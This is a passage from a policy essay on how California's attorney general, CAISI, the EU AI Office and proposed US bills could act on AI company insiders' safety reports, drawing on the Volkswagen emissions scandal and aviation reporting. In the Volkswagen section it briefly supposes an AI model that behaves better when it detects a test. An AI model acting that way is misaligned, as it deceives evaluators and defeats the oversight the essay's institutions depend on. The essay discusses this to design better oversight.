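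One or two people also can't cover every subject, so their most valuable work in a quiet month might be to recruit a specialist, such as a biologist, whom they could call when they get busy.

Pay is a bigger obstacle. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. A state can't match that. It could still recruit academics or former lab employees, though the former employees may own shares in a company the office is investigating. Several states could also share a team, much as 15 attorneys general sent a joint letter to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. A shared team would see more cases and keep its skills more current, but insiders' files would then move between states with different records laws.

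### A technical body that advises the lawyers

An attorney general could instead sign an agreement with a technical body such as CAISI. The lawyers would keep control of the case, and the body's scientists would answer questions about the evidence. The agreement would specify how quickly the scientists had to reply, who would store hazardous information, and what the scientists could tell the company. California doesn't seem to have such an agreement with CAISI.

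SB 53 provides some of the legal basis. It lets the attorney general and OES pass on the reports they receive, so the attorney general could already send the pathogen report to CAISI. But the clause makes sharing optional, sets no deadline, and doesn't require either office to tell the insider where the report went. It also doesn't mention universities, other states or foreign governments. The attorney general could probably still hire a university biologist as a consultant, but would have much weaker grounds for sending the report to the UK institute.

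The clause also omits the summaries that large developers send to OES about catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An attorney general would want to compare those summaries with an insider's account. OES might hesitate to share them because it has a strict duty to limit access, and the attorney general might have to demand the assessments from the company. The legislature could fix both problems with a short amendment that adds the summaries to the clause and requires the attorney general to get a technical opinion within a week or so whenever a covered employee reports a danger.

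Depending on a federal body is risky for a state. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose rules generally require employees to get permission before testifying about their work in a case to which the United States isn't a party. If the administration disliked a state's lawsuit, the department could refuse permission, and the state could lose its best witness. An attorney general would do better to use CAISI for early advice and hire an independent expert for the trial.

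### How engineers helped to prosecute Volkswagen

The case against Volkswagen over its diesel cars is a good precedent. In 2014, university researchers found that two of the company's models gave off far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in laboratory tests. Engineers at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution agency, spent more than a year trying to find out why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software. The engineers retested the cars and found they still broke the limit. The board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then made clear that they wouldn't approve the next year's diesels without an explanation.

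In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee told the board, against instructions from superiors, that the cars treated their exhaust differently on a test stand. The company formally admitted the cheating about two weeks later.

Lawyers then used the engineers' findings to secure penalties. In 2016, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying back cars and compensating owners, in settlements with parties including the Justice Department and California's attorney general. In 2017, it pleaded guilty to three federal felonies and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Prosecutors would have struggled to build this case without engineers, because the cheating showed only when somebody tested the cars in the right way. An AI model that behaves better when it detects a test would pose much the same difficulty.

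Volkswagen couldn't sell new cars in California without the air board's approval, and CAISI has no similar power. The board's threat to withhold approval seems to have done more to end the delay than its engineers' questions did. The engineers could also get cars to test from their owners, but CAISI can't get an unreleased model from customers. Even with these advantages, the engineers needed more than a year, and an AI company could release several models in that time.

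### A dedicated office for AI disclosures

In April 2025, Bullock and Arnold proposed a secure hotline or office that would give AI insiders a single place to report. They argued that what a government does with a disclosure may matter even more than protecting the person who made it. They also saw value in building the capacity to respond before anyone can be sure which dangers from future AI systems will turn out to be real.

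They don't say in their comments where the office should sit or what powers it should have. In California, it could be a small team of technical staff and lawyers that receives every report about AI, works out what it means, and sends it to whichever office can act. Insiders would no longer have to decide whether they were reporting a catastrophic risk, a breach of law or an incident. But the legislature would also have to protect all three kinds of report.

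California hasn't created this office, and the EU AI Office's inbox is the closest working example.

An office that only sorts reports would add another handover, like the one from Boston to New York that caused the complaint about Madoff to fail. A dedicated office would need at least the right to a written answer from whoever it sent a report to. It would also hold several labs' secrets and most dangerous transcripts in one place, which would make it an obvious target for hackers. It might receive only a handful of reports a year, so legislators looking for savings might close it after a quiet year.

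### One body that evaluates and enforces

The EU's AI Office receives disclosures and employs both technical evaluators and lawyers. A specialist there who doubts a company's answer can help write the next legal demand instead of trying to persuade another agency to send one. The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the Office to a serious risk, and the Office can respond by evaluating the model. A second opinion from such a panel could greatly strengthen an insider's report.

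Combining the roles removes a useful check. A separate team of lawyers may notice that the scientists' evidence is thin. In a combined body, the people who first judged a model dangerous may also help decide the penalty, and they may find it hard to admit a mistake. The company can appeal to a court, but a mistaken order could delay its product for months first. A combined body could also fail to act on a real danger. If the Commission's leaders wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington, they could stop the technical and legal work together, and no other European office would have the same powers to help the insider.

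Putting legal power and technical skill in one organisation doesn't guarantee that its staff will share what they know. The SEC's investigators never consulted the agency's own international experts about Madoff. The AI Office has separate units for safety and compliance, so it will need a routine for passing reports between them. There is no public record yet of the office issuing an order that began with an insider's report.

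### A firmer legal basis for CAISI

The U.S. proposal that has advanced furthest is the House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Its June draft would establish CAISI in law for five years. CAISI would still test models under voluntary agreements, in classified and unclassified evaluations. Its director could publish the results and send recommendations directly to the National Security Council, but the draft explicitly gives the director no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority.

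That sentence could hurt insiders in California, where it is already uncertain whether CAISI counts as "a federal authority" under SB 53. An employer who fired someone for reporting to CAISI could quote Congress to argue that CAISI doesn't count.

The draft also authorises only $20 million a year, less than the $26 million that the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs for basic evaluations. It lets the Commerce secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules, with pay capped at the vice president's salary. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the funding insufficient and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the cap on experts, but withdrew both. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, but it still needed votes in the full House and the Senate.

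Members of Congress proposed much stronger powers in the autumn. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Power over a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, if the company agrees | None | Approved by a House committee in June |
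| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce secretary could block it | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The company would need approval first | Announced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government could block a dangerous model | Revised version of a July bill |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to the European arrangement. An employee worried about a pathogen test could talk to a federal evaluator in the same building, who could examine the model and report to an official with power to stop its release. Evaluators who work so closely with a company may come to see things its way. Bank regulators, who have long placed examiners inside large banks, have faced this criticism. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that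 most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". By contrast, in July the original FRONTIER Act aimed to avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Under the newer bills, an attorney general could keep suing under SB 53 while a federal regulator tested the models. A regulator that could block a release would surely be a "federal authority", which would settle the doubt about reporting to it.

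Companies have proposed weaker versions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential Anthropic draft that relies on private evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and whom the labs could pay. The evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk of the most serious kinds. The word "imminent" could exclude the pathogen report, since a novice might need months to use the model's instructions.

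OpenAI's proposal would require a CAISI evaluation before a model's release, but CAISI couldn't block the model, and the company could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. It adds that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

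The federal government already holds back some models without a law written for the purpose. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without explicit authority from Congress. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar complaint about the export controls on Anthropic's Fable and wants legislation as soon as possible. A statute could help insiders as well as companies by naming the office that makes these decisions and giving employees a protected way to reach it.

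None of this is likely to become law soon. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their full draft on 2 December and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again. The sponsors may have a better chance in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also favours a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

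### Federal rules that California could enforce

SB 53 provides a way to combine federal standards with state enforcement. OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk and whose rules on reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A company can then tell OES that it will follow the federal rules instead. It complies with SB 53's section on incident reports as long as it follows those rules, and violates SB 53 if it breaks them.

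Because guidance documents qualify, CAISI could have more influence than it appears to. It could publish guidance, written by its scientists, on which incidents to report and how. If OES designated that guidance and a company chose to follow it, California's attorney general could enforce it.

The disadvantage for California is that the federal rules needn't require companies to send their reports to the state. If a company chose the federal route, OES might stop receiving its incident reports, and the attorney general would have less to compare with an insider's account. The provision doesn't affect the employee protections or the duty to follow a safety framework, which are in other sections. OES doesn't appear to have designated any federal rules so far. The obvious candidate is a federal law requiring incident reports, such as the SAFE AI Act, but Congress hasn't passed one.

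### The case for keeping the offices apart

A technical body that helps prosecutors may lose some of the voluntary access it depends on. If a company's lawyers thought anything an evaluator saw could end up in a complaint like California's against OpenAI, they would probably advise sharing less. The loss would affect routine testing, like the work that found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, as well as insiders' reports.

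Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, no federal, state, local or tribal government could use information that a developer gave CAISI for its work "to regulate" the developer's related activities. CAISI would also need the developer's consent to make the information public.

This protection may go too far. A company could give CAISI a damaging test result and then argue that no state could use it. An attorney general could reply that suing over a false statement isn't regulation. The House draft's wording helps the attorney general because it doesn't mention enforcement actions, while a similar ban in a 2015 federal law on sharing information about cyber threats expressly includes them. A court would probably also let the state use the same document if the state got it through a subpoena or from an insider, but the draft should make that explicit.

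Aviation has successfully separated the agency that receives safety reports from the one that enforces the rules. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally can't use those reports to punish them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The system has received around two million reports. But pilots are often reporting their own mistakes and want to avoid punishment, whereas an AI insider is usually reporting an employer and wants somebody to act.

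The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, is a closer model for CAISI. It can compel companies to provide evidence, but Congress has barred the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Lawyers can still use much of the factual material its investigators collect. A technical body can therefore have the legal power to compel evidence and stay out of arguments about blame.

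It is hard to estimate how much cooperation a technical body would lose by helping prosecutors. With the invented numbers used earlier for joined offices, an insider would do better by reporting to both offices separately only if the chance of understanding a report fell from 0.9 to below about 0.47. That seems a large fall, but the calculation covers only insiders' reports, and CAISI learns most of what it knows from ordinary testing.

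As a compromise, the technical body could advise prosecutors only on evidence the prosecutors had obtained themselves. CAISI's scientists could read the insider's transcript and the company's subpoenaed records, while a different team kept the results of voluntary testing. Companies might not trust this separation at first, since both teams would work for the same director. Their trust would matter much less if Congress required them to provide access to their models.
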